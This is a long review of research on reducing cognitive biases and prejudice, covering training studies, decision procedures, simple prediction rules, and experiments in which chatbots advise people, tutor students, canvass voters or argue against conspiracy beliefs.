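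*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a single lesson of about 90 minutes with 1,668 pupils from 40 schools in Spain. An instructor gave pupils a metal ring and said that it improved physical and mental performance. Volunteers tried a balance exercise first without the ring and then with it, so they had already warmed up when they put it on. The instructor then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained how a proper comparison would have exposed the trick.

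Afterwards, pupils tested an imaginary drug on 40 imaginary patients, deciding who should get it and observing who recovered. Those who had taken the lesson were less likely to believe that a useless drug had caused the recoveries than pupils who had attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel. The effect was medium to large, and in a follow-up with 353 pupils it lasted six months. However, the lesson had included an example about a useless cold remedy, so pupils only had to apply the idea to a similar case.

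Results like these are better than average. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) combined 41 randomized trials of debiasing lessons and found a pooled effect of 0.26 on a scale much like *d*. That would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. They found 54 trials in all, with 10,941 participants, but could not combine the other 13. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they too considered it an open question whether the learning carries over to life outside the classroom.

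**Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?**, by members of the team, reports that games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias hardly changed, which is a reason for caution about the detective game's success in reducing it. That success may depend on features that most lessons lack.

### What expertise does for moral judgment

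None of these lessons dealt with moral judgment as such. Professional philosophers have had far more practice in moral reasoning than any training study could provide, yet in experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the wording and order of moral cases, which should be irrelevant, still affected philosophers' verdicts. Morewedge and colleagues, citing the 2012 study, note that philosophers with training in logic reversed their preferences between similar dilemmas just as other academics did.

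Doctors have a similar weakness in their own field. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which physicians' choice between treatments depended on whether they read how many patients survive or how many die, although both figures convey the same information. Weather forecasters predict rain very accurately, but in a study that Axt and To describe, they were more overconfident than university students on general-knowledge questions.

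Axt and To list abundant practice, a clear measure of success and feedback among the conditions for effective training. Weather forecasters get feedback the next day, when they see whether they were right. A philosopher who judges a dilemma differently because of the case that came before it gets no such feedback, because no event reveals the right answer. Someone could point out the inconsistency by presenting the cases in both orders, which is a kind of feedback, but people rarely get it in ordinary moral life.

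Moral education may still be useful despite these results, since philosophers may know more of the relevant arguments and be better at spotting bad ones. But a person can get much better at moral reasoning and still be just as easily influenced by wording and order. Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant, which is meant to improve its users by questioning their reasons, would have to overcome this problem.

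### Considering the opposite

Another approach gives people a procedure to follow while they are deciding. The best known is "consider the opposite", in which a person reaches a provisional judgment, then looks for specific reasons it might be wrong before settling on an answer. When judging evidence, the person can ask the more specific question of whether they would think a study was just as good if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

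That question reduced bias in the experiment where asking people to be objective made no difference. Both instructions are requests for fairness, but the question also includes a way to achieve it. Axt and To report that similar prompts have reduced overconfidence, anchoring and hindsight bias (the feeling that one knew all along how something would turn out). In another experiment, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as someone who disagreed with them might. The average of their two guesses was more accurate than the average when they imagined someone who agreed with them.

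Researchers aren't sure why thinking of counterarguments works. It may bring neglected evidence to mind, or it may just make people less certain, whatever the evidence. Becoming less certain would help someone who is 95% sure of a claim that deserves 70% confidence, but harm someone who has good reason to be 95% sure. Researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations by testing only questions on which people are overconfident.

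The procedure's effect also depends on what people can think of. In an experiment about whether a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter, having participants explain a second possible relationship made them read the evidence more accurately, but a follow-up suggested that this happens only when the alternative is believable. Aczel and colleagues warn that listing too many counterarguments can backfire. This may be because people judge an outcome partly by how easily they can imagine it. If someone can find two reasons against a decision but struggles to find ten, the difficulty may make the decision seem sounder than before.

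In 2024, Axt and To knew of no study that had used the procedure to reduce discrimination. They suggest that, before voting, parole board members could explain why the opposite decision might be right. This would bring out reasons the members had overlooked but, like Socratic questioning, it might not reveal a preference they didn't know they had, such as one for attractive prisoners.

### Changing the set-up of the decision

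A preference like that is easier to counter before people see the options. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked students to choose a police chief from one male and one female applicant, one streetwise and the other well educated. The man was streetwise for half the participants and well educated for the other half. Students who saw everything at once tended to choose the man either way. They could treat whichever strength he had as the one the job required.

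Other students had to say which quality mattered more before they saw the applicants, and this reduced the discrimination. They didn't have to recognise or even suspect any bias in themselves, because they could no longer adjust the criterion to suit the candidate. Later experiments support the idea. Axt and To describe a contest between 30 ways of reducing favouritism towards attractive applicants, in which committing to criteria in advance was among the most successful. The best method was practice with immediate feedback, so narrow training can work as well as a better decision procedure when people practise the same task they will face.

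Choosing criteria in advance can still lead to unfair decisions if the criteria themselves are unfair. Axt and To give the example of a bank officer who decides in advance to judge loan applicants by their payment history. This criterion can disadvantage Black applicants even if the officer applies it the same way to everyone, because past policies kept Black Americans out of many kinds of lending. Committing to the criterion in advance stops the officer from bending it, but also from noticing partway through that it is unfair.

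Defaults require even less of people, because a default is what happens if they do nothing. Changing a default can have large effects, with an average of *d* = 0.68 in a meta-analysis that Axt and To cite. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues describe, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination if they received an appointment they could cancel than if they received a link for booking one. Defaults can also reduce group differences. In several studies, women were less likely than men to enter a competition when they had to opt in, but just as likely when entry was the default.

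But a default moves people towards an option that someone else has chosen, without improving their judgment. Defaults are useful when that option is right for most people, as a flu vaccination may be, but there is no sensible default for deciding which of two patients should get a kidney.

A checklist ensures that certain questions come up but leaves the decision to the person. Aczel and colleagues count checklists among the aids that have repeatedly compensated for human fallibility. Korteling and colleagues also recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. This is similar to considering the opposite, but it is on the agenda, so nobody has to remember to do it.

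### Simple rules against expert judgment

The oldest of these aids is a formula. In a classic study that Axt and To recount, a psychologist looked at how his own department selected graduate students. Professors read each application, with its grades, test scores and letters, and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 6. The psychologist put applicants' undergraduate grades, their scores on a standard admissions test and the rigour of their college on a common scale and simply added them up. The sum predicted first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

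The professors did worse than the formula even though they had all the information it used and more. One advantage of a formula is that it treats the same facts the same way every time, whereas a professor may give grades more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, or let a charming letter outweigh the grades. A 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, cited by Morewedge and colleagues, reported that highly trained professionals were also less accurate than very simple mathematical models in parole decisions, personnel evaluations and psychological testing.

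A later study covered more than 100,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Judges could consider the charge, the criminal record and much else, but a rule that used only the defendant's age and any history of missing court dates was better than the judges at predicting who would fail to appear. Simplicity and consistency alone don't explain such results, because a rule based on two irrelevant facts, such as height and shoe size, would be just as simple and consistent but useless for prediction.

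These comparisons all concern forecasts that someone could check. They show that a rule can predict missed court dates better than a judge can. But they don't settle how great a risk would justify keeping someone in jail, or whether it is fair to count youth against a defendant. A formula may also repeat past discrimination, as the bank officer's criterion does. People have to agree on what a rule for a moral decision should aim at before anyone can write a useful one.

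Even where such a rule exists, it covers only the decisions that somebody foresaw. Korteling and colleagues think that improving the setting in which people decide is more promising than improving how they think, and the evidence on training gives them some support. Someone who fixes the criteria before seeing the applicants doesn't need to remember their training or suspect that they are biased. But a hiring rule like this doesn't help when a manager decides whom to mentor or whose complaint to believe. Those decisions often come up in conversation, with no form to fill in, so the manager can rely only on what they have retained from training.

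## Experiments on AI help against cognitive biases

A chatbot might help with decisions that no form or hiring rule covers, because people can describe almost any situation to it and get advice within seconds. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies psychology to public policy, tested whether such advice reduces some well-known cognitive biases. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports the results for 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. The chatbot, Pip, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

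BIT randomly divided participants into four groups. The first had no AI. The second could chat with Pip below each question but didn't have to. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but BIT had told this version of Pip to withhold answers and prompt reflection with questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

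BIT's summary instead describes the third group as people who saw AI advice by default. The account in the methods section is probably right, because Pip's instructions provide for users writing "Please help with this question", and the appendix links the high dropout to the time and effort of making people engage with AI.

For each bias, participants also saw one of two randomly assigned versions of a problem. The versions differed in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, so the gap between the two groups' answers measures the bias.

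| Size of the bias | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra share keeping a worse room they had paid for in full | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after bad luck | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
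| Decoy: drop in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points* | 30 points* | 17 points |

The figures are rounded, and several are derived from BIT's regression estimates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no AI, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance alone.

### Where the advice reduced bias

In the sunk-cost problem, participants had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting when the local library offered them a better room for free. Some had paid a nonrefundable $300 for the hotel, while others had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270. The library was the better choice either way. Without AI, about 23% of those who had paid the deposit kept the hotel, compared with about 52% of those who had paid in full. Among those required to use AI, the figures were about 16% and 32%. The gap shrank because fewer people made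 the mistake in both versions. This is a better result than the letting agent's, whose gap closed because he became harder on everyone.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants imagined being a taxi driver who takes a passenger to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. In one version the trip goes smoothly, and in the other a truck holds them up and the passenger misses the flight. One such delay is no reason to switch to the worse route next time, but without AI, the share of participants choosing the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after the smooth trip. With required AI, the difference was only 10 points. BIT's regression table seems to have the two outcomes reversed. If they are swapped to match the text, the table implies that among participants whose passenger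 missed the flight, about 65% chose the worse route without AI and about 31% did so with required AI.

In the anchoring test, participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a number randomly set at 100 or 50,000, and then made their own estimate. The true figure is about 9,900. Without AI, the median estimate was 589 after the low number and about 24,000 higher after the high one. Requiring participants to use AI cut that difference to about 2,000 and raised the median after the low number to about 8,800.

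The anchoring result is the largest of the three in relative terms, but it is the least informative about debiasing, because Pip could supply a figure close to the official one, as a search engine could have done. A judge deciding how much compensation an injured person deserves has no such figure to look up, so an advisor would have to counter the anchor's influence directly.

### How the advice made the decoy more effective

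The decoy problem offered a magazine subscription. Online access cost $59, and the print edition with online access cost $125. Half the participants also saw a third option, the print edition alone for $125. People have little reason to choose it, since the bundle costs the same, but sellers include decoys like this to make the bundle look like a bargain.

BIT measured the effect as the drop in the share of people choosing the cheap option when the decoy was present. The drop was about 10 points without AI and 30 points with required AI. Contrary to earlier studies, the decoy didn't make the bundle more popular without AI, so the 10-point drop apparently came from people choosing the decoy itself. There was therefore no ordinary decoy effect for Pip to reduce, and its advice seems to have created one.

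BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest how. When the decoy was absent, Pip sometimes warned that the expensive option was a price anchor pushing people towards the cheap one, which misuses the concept. When the decoy was present, Pip could correctly identify it and explain that it pushes people towards the bundle, but the same reply then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice on a direct comparison. The comparison with the decoy is what makes the bundle look good, so a user who followed this advice would buy the bundle despite having been told how the decoy works.

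A newer model might not make this mistake. But the user's willingness to follow advice, which reduced the sunk-cost effect, also makes bad advice harmful. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg had people choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

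### Whether consistency about trolleys counts as debiasing

BIT's moral problem had two cases, which every participant considered in random order. In one, Denise can divert a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, Frank can save five people from a train only by shoving a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the train, but few approve of shoving the man. Among participants who saw Denise's case first, the gap between the two approval rates was significantly smaller with reflective AI than without AI.

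BIT suggests that reflection made people notice how similar the cases are and judge them more consistently. However, inconsistency is a sign of bias only if the difference between the cases is morally irrelevant, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. For a utilitarian, both cases are a choice between one death and five. A Kantian can reply that Frank uses the man's body as a means to stop the train, whereas Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. BIT acknowledges this Kantian distinction.

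BIT's regression for all participants implies that the two approval rates moved closer together because approval of shoving the man rose from about 14% to about 27%, while approval of diverting the train stayed at roughly 85%. A utilitarian could see this change as a correction, though a Kantian would consider it a new error.

Testing the effect of case order would be fairer, since both sides agree that order shouldn't matter. If reflection reduced bias, people's verdicts should have depended less on which case they saw first. BIT reported the narrowing for only one order, which is little evidence that order had stopped mattering.

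### What remained when the AI was gone

BIT then removed Pip and gave everyone two new problems. In the sunk-cost problem, participants were planning to see a film when they read terrible reviews, and only some had already bought a ticket. The other was a decoy problem about gym memberships. BIT found no significant difference between the groups in the size of either effect.

Participants in the required-AI group had just received advice that money already spent shouldn't affect where to hold a meeting. Minutes later, they faced a similar problem about a cinema ticket instead of a hotel booking. If the advice had taught them a general lesson, it should have affected their answers to this problem, but it had no detectable effect. The harmful advice about the decoy had no detectable effect on later answers either.

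This doesn't rule out a small effect, and BIT didn't retest outcome bias or anchoring, where the advice had made more difference. The follow-up was also in the same session, so it doesn't show what would happen after months of regular use. Still, BIT found no lasting benefit even from the reflective version of Pip, which was supposed to support people's own thinking.

Dropout makes even the effects seen during AI use less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 83% with optional AI, 70% with required AI and 65% with reflective AI. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, so the last two groups needed about ten minutes for a survey that the first group finished in six. Those who stayed may be more patient than those who left, and patience might reduce bias by itself. Finishers looked similar across groups in age, education and other recorded traits, but BIT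 did not measure patience.

BIT checked how much this could matter by removing participants from the fuller groups in whatever way would change the results most. In this worst case, some effects shrank substantially or reversed. The actual dropouts are unlikely to have been so extreme, but the exact effect sizes are less certain than they would normally be with random assignment.

### Answering before asking

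People can also fail to use good advice when it is available. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People without AI got 33% of the puzzles right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group answered each puzzle alone, then saw it again with ChatGPT available. They got 38% right the first time and 67% the second.

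Answering first may have worked mainly by getting people to ask ChatGPT for help. The researchers had prepared three prompts for each puzzle, all of which led to accurate replies. The 41 people who had ChatGPT from the start used only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 people asked it nothing. The 39 people who answered first used 52 prompts. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the puzzle twice, which the experiment couldn't rule out because nobody answered twice without AI. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone could solve a similar puzzle alone afterwards.

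### Advisors that question, argue or warn

BIT's reflective Pip, which comes closest to the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, didn't significantly reduce any of the four cognitive biases. It may have done some harm, because among people who had paid only the hotel deposit, the share who kept the worse room was about 7 percentage points higher with reflective Pip than without AI.

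Pip's questions may have been too general. BIT allowed this version to name common decision traps, but most of its suggested questions were like "What would a successful outcome look like?" Someone who wants to get their money's worth from the hotel can answer that sincerely and still keep the booking. Such questions don't push people to look for reasons against their own answer, as "consider the opposite" does.

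Mental effort is another possible reason. In Pilli and Nallur's *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 1,648 people worked through classic decision problems while talking to a chatbot. Some first had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings the chatbot described only in relation to one another. This tiring conversation strengthened people's biases on some of the problems, including their tendency to stick with the existing option. Pip's questions were much easier, so they may not have had the same effect.

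Questioning takes time, but people don't always resent it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that students spent 13.3 minutes with a Socratic AI tutor, compared with 6.8 minutes with one that gave the correct answer. Students still rated the Socratic tutor as less of a burden to use than tutors that only explained. This may be because they were trying to learn, whereas BIT's participants mostly had a survey to finish.

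*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomized trials from 2025 in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from politically slanted or neutral versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People with slanted assistants performed better, engaged more and were less biased in their evaluations than those with neutral ones, especially when the assistant's slant opposed their own politics. But participants underrated the help they got from slanted assistants and overrated the help they got from neutral ones. These misjudgments disappeared when participants had two assistants, with slants on either side of their own view.

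These results make sense if an opponent gives people something to argue with, while a neutral assistant makes it easy to accept whatever it provides. An opponent also supplies objections that people might not think of when they are only asked to consider the opposite. But the trials measured how well people did tasks with the assistant, so they don't show that anyone later judged more fairly without it.

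Distrust can also make people resist good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that the model was biased against their party. The conversations reduced belief in the misconceptions in every group, but the strongest version of the warning cut that reduction by 28%. People who read that version also wrote and argued more. In the slanted-assistant trials more engagement went with better judgment, but here people were arguing against the consensus of academic economists, so provoking an argument helps only if people can tell which claims to resist.

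Some developers are trying warnings instead. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a browser extension that detects wording likely to exploit a reader's cognitive biases and can rewrite it. General warnings about bias have achieved little, but a warning attached to a particular sentence at least shows people where to look. The developers list studies of the tool's effect on users as future work.

### Tests after days and weeks

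In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to change their minds if they were wrong, judged it again, and then judged new items without the chatbot. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. On the new items, however, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes.

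The study had no group without AI, so it can't establish that the chatbot eroded participants' skill. Tiredness or boredom could have caused some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of retention. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. There is no sign that participants learned to spot fakes, and only weak evidence that they got worse.

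Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate before getting help, and those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate. This may not support Socratic advisors, because the chatbot responded to what each person had just answered. The difference in accuracy may have come first, with good judges prompting more questions and poor judges prompting more corrections.

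Randomized trials give clearer evidence of harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) tested 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but they did significantly worse without it afterward and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and so lose the experience of working through difficulties. The tasks didn't measure cognitive bias, but spotting a bias in one's own reasoning also takes persistence.

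### Explanations and ready answers in learning

Education researchers have run many more trials that test students without AI help. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the AI Hub for Education, draws on a repository of 1,686 papers, 52 of which had strong evidence of cause and effect. Students seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

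In one of these trials, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, using either AI or conventional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports the gain as 0.27 standard deviations. The gain lasted better among students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had mainly asked for drafts. Students who relied on AI for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but not when they later wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

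Withholding answers doesn't reliably improve learning either. Turkish high-school students did better on an exam after practising with a tutor that gave hints than after practising with an ordinary chatbot. But in a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers had provided guidance for the tutor in the Turkish study, while an AI system generated the hints in the American trial. They also report a study in which making students try a task before they could use AI didn't significantly improve learning. In *Thinking Twice*, the same sequence had helped people solve puzzles, but only while ChatGPT was available.

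These results don't support a general preference for questions over answers, so a landlord might learn as much from a clear explanation of why a refusal was unfair as from Socratic questions. But unlike a student sitting an exam, he would have to notice for himself when the lesson applies. Walker and colleagues report follow-up gains that lasted between three days and a week, and they found no evidence on whether such gains last longer.

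## Experiments on reducing prejudice, by people and by chatbots

There is no correct answer to look up for how warmly to feel towards immigrants, as there is for an exam question, and people who hold a prejudice may see nothing in it to correct. Psychologists tried many ways of reducing prejudice before chatbots existed, and any chatbot has to be judged against what those methods achieved.

### Implicit associations that change for a few hours

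People asked directly about their prejudices may give polite answers, so many researchers use timed tests. In the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, researchers say that person has an implicit preference for white people.

In 2014, Lai and colleagues compared 17 short exercises meant to reduce this preference in people who weren't Black. Eight worked, according to *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*. The better exercises showed people examples that contradicted the stereotype, trained new associations through repeated pairing, or taught a strategy for overriding the biased response. Exercises that asked people to take a Black person's perspective or think about equality did little. None of the 17 consistently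 changed the racial preferences people stated openly.

In 2016, Lai and colleagues retested nine exercises that had an immediate effect, to see how long it lasted. None of the nine still made a difference when people took the test again several hours to several days later, according to *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*.

One longer programme seemed to do better. It treats prejudice as a habit and teaches several techniques for breaking it, such as noticing a stereotyped reaction and replacing it. In the first trial, with 91 undergraduates, implicit bias fell and was still lower eight weeks later. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* reports that two larger trials confirmed that the training also made people more aware of their own bias and more concerned about it. But *Eliminating Explicit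 and Implicit Biases in Health Care* notes that nobody had reproduced the lasting drop in implicit bias.

Even a lasting drop in implicit bias scores might not much change how people are treated. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 experiments in 2019 and found that procedures which changed implicit scores generally produced only trivial changes in behaviour. The changes in scores also didn't account for the changes in behaviour. Perhaps the associations that the test measures don't cause much discrimination, or perhaps a short exercise changes how people perform on the test without changing the associations. Either way, a better score is poor evidence that a landlord will treat tenants more fairly.

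### Diversity training at work

The wider research on prejudice has similar weaknesses. Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments in 2021 and found that 76% tested brief, light interventions whose long-term effects were unclear. They also saw signs that experiments with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the interventions look more effective than they are.

In one of the more demanding tests, from 2019, Chang, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global company to a short online course on bias or to a placebo course, then tracked real workplace decisions, such as whom to mentor, for up to 20 weeks. The bias course improved attitudes but didn't change behaviour in groups of employees who had initially been less supportive of women. It changed some behaviour in groups that were already strongly supportive.

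Companies have spent heavily on such courses despite this mixed record. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) point out in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* that US federal policy has dismantled many of these courses since 2025. They see chatbots as a possible replacement that is cheap and adapts to each person.

### Deep canvassing

Most of the chatbot trials are attempts to match a human method called deep canvassing. A deep canvasser mostly asks questions and listens, instead of delivering a message and moving on to the next door as an ordinary canvasser does. Peoria Public Radio's *Study Finds Deep Conversations Can Reduce Transgender Prejudice* (2016) describes how the method came out of work at the Los Angeles LGBT Center, where David Fleischer directed the Leadership LAB.

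In a conversation about transgender people, the voter first gives an opinion, which the canvasser accepts without arguing. The canvasser then asks whether the voter knows anyone who is transgender, how close they are and how the voter felt when they first met. The next question is about the voter's own life, and The Advocate quotes it as "Have you ever been judged for who you are?" Most people have a story about this. The canvasser may tell one too, then helps the voter connect that experience with what transgender people go through. The canvasser returns to the political question only at the end, and asks whether the voter sees it differently.

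The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016). Some voters had the conversation, for about ten minutes, and others talked about recycling. Prejudice fell in the first group by more than Americans' homophobia fell on average between 1998 and 2012, and the difference between the groups lasted three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against it. Canvassers who weren't transgender were effective too.

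Later effects were much smaller. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the two experiments on transgender people, the effects were *d* = 0.08 and 0.04. An effect of 0.08 means that the average canvassed voter was less prejudiced than about 53% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. In the immigration experiment, arguments alone had no effect, but conversations in which canvasser and voter also exchanged stories reduced prejudice for at least four months.

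These gains are modest for a method that needs hundreds of trained people, but they have lasted for months, which no one has shown for most alternatives.

### Chatbots as canvassers

A chatbot can ask many people the same questions at once. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an LLM about immigration or to have a similarly structured conversation about smartphones. Those who talked about immigration were less prejudiced afterwards (*d* = 0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, around the 2024 US election, they still scored 2.56 points lower on a 100-point measure of prejudice.

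This is the best evidence that a chatbot can reduce a prejudice for more than a few days. The trial had a proper comparison conversation, and the follow-up took place when immigration was a bitter campaign issue. The effect is small, however. It looks similar to what human canvassers achieved in 2020, but the two sets of experiments used different measures and different kinds of participant, and none of them randomly assigned people to either a human or an AI canvasser.

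Costello and colleagues also analysed the transcripts of the immigration conversations. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only provided information didn't predict any change. This fits the doorstep experiments, though participants who readily admit their lack of experience may simply be easier to persuade.

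Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial, reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, but its results are harder to interpret. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to have either about six exchanges with GPT-4o on transgender rights or no conversation. Beforehand, everyone filled in a questionnaire on how important they considered five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers told the chatbot to follow the steps of deep canvassing and to appeal to the values each person ranked highest. It might mention transgender veterans to someone who valued loyalty, or the views of medical associations to someone who respected authority.

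Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations immediately afterwards, depending on the outcome and the method of analysis. The table gives the estimates from the most heavily adjusted analysis, including those from a week later. The feeling thermometer is a scale from 0 to 100 for how warmly people feel towards a group.

| Outcome | Right after the conversation | One week later |
|---|---|---|
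| Feeling thermometer | 3.9 points* | 1.7 points |
| Agreement with statements on transgender rights | 0.09 standard deviations* | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Intention to act, for example by signing a petition | 0.23 standard deviations* | 0.04 standard deviations |
| All three combined | 0.22 standard deviations* | 0.10 standard deviations |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. Within a week, more than half of the gain in warmth and most of the gain in the intention to act had disappeared. Agreement with the statements hardly changed, but only 1,155 people took part in the second round, too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

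Even the immediate gains are uncertain, because 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the others. Someone who dislikes transgender people might well quit when a chatbot starts arguing for their rights, which would leave a friendlier group to answer the survey. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways, and the effects remained. When they assumed instead that the dropouts were as unfavourable to their conclusion as possible, only the effect on intentions clearly remained.

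The trial also can't show which part of the conversation mattered, since the control group talked to nobody. A control chat about smartphones, for example, would have taken as much time and patience. The chatbot tailored its arguments less than the researchers intended. In roughly nine out of ten conversations, it relied most on fairness, whatever the participant cared about. It used both of a participant's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Participants whose values more closely matched the chatbot's arguments warmed more at first, but not over the following week.

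Unequal dropout also affected an earlier design, an agent that sent prewritten messages and other people's stories over social media. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, after statistical adjustment, the agent reduced prejudice against transgender people. Under worst-case assumptions about the participants who dropped out, they couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

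### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Some prejudices involve factual claims, which a chatbot can dispute directly. The method goes back to a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An LLM then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, responding to the evidence they had given. According to Jeboda and colleagues, belief fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and the effect was undiminished two months later. People who said the theory was central to their worldview also changed their minds.

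In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used the method on beliefs such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). About half of the Americans they surveyed thought at least one of six such claims was more likely true than false, and these 1,224 people took part in the experiment. The first group discussed their belief with an LLM instructed to debunk it. The second discussed the pros and cons of working from home. The third also discussed working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

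On a 100-point scale, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 13 points more than the conversation about working from home, a difference equal to 16% of the starting level. It also reduced belief by 9 points more than the warning message. Participants might lower their ratings just to please the researchers, but the warning made the researchers' preferred answer just as obvious and had much less effect. Several rounds of argument may still put more pressure on a person to please the researchers than one message does.

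Participants' average rating of Jews didn't change significantly. Many already gave favourable ratings while believing the theory, so they had less room to improve. Among the 266 who started below the midpoint of the scale, ratings rose by about 7 points more than in the control group, a gain of 25%. Rabb and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's starting attitude, so they didn't choose this subgroup after seeing the results. However, the subgroup is small and was spread across three groups.

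### What "half the effect remained" means

Five to six weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 participants came back. Rabb and colleagues report that, by their measure of persistence, about half of the effect remained, both for belief and for the attitudes of those who had disliked Jews.

The researchers used each participant's change during the first session to predict their change between the start and the follow-up. The result would be 1 if people had kept all of their initial change, and 0 if the initial change did not help predict where they ended up. It was 0.49 for belief and 0.53 for attitudes.

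But this calculation includes changes that the chatbot didn't cause. For example, a man might rate Jews 10 points higher after the debunking conversation, and a woman might rate them 10 points higher after chatting about working from home, perhaps because she thought harder the second time. If both are still 5 points above their starting point a month later, both fit a persistence of 0.5, although debunking didn't cause her change. People who are easily moved on the first day may also differ in other ways from people who aren't. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and call its results only suggestive.

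A simpler test compares everyone randomly assigned to the debunking chatbot with everyone else at follow-up. It found a lasting effect on belief, but no significant effect on attitudes among people who had disliked Jews. If these 266 people returned at the same rate as everyone else, about 65 were left in each group, which would make half of the original 7 points hard to detect. The test also averages over everyone in the debunking group, including people whose views the chatbot never changed. So the warmer attitudes may have lasted, but the trial doesn't establish that they did.

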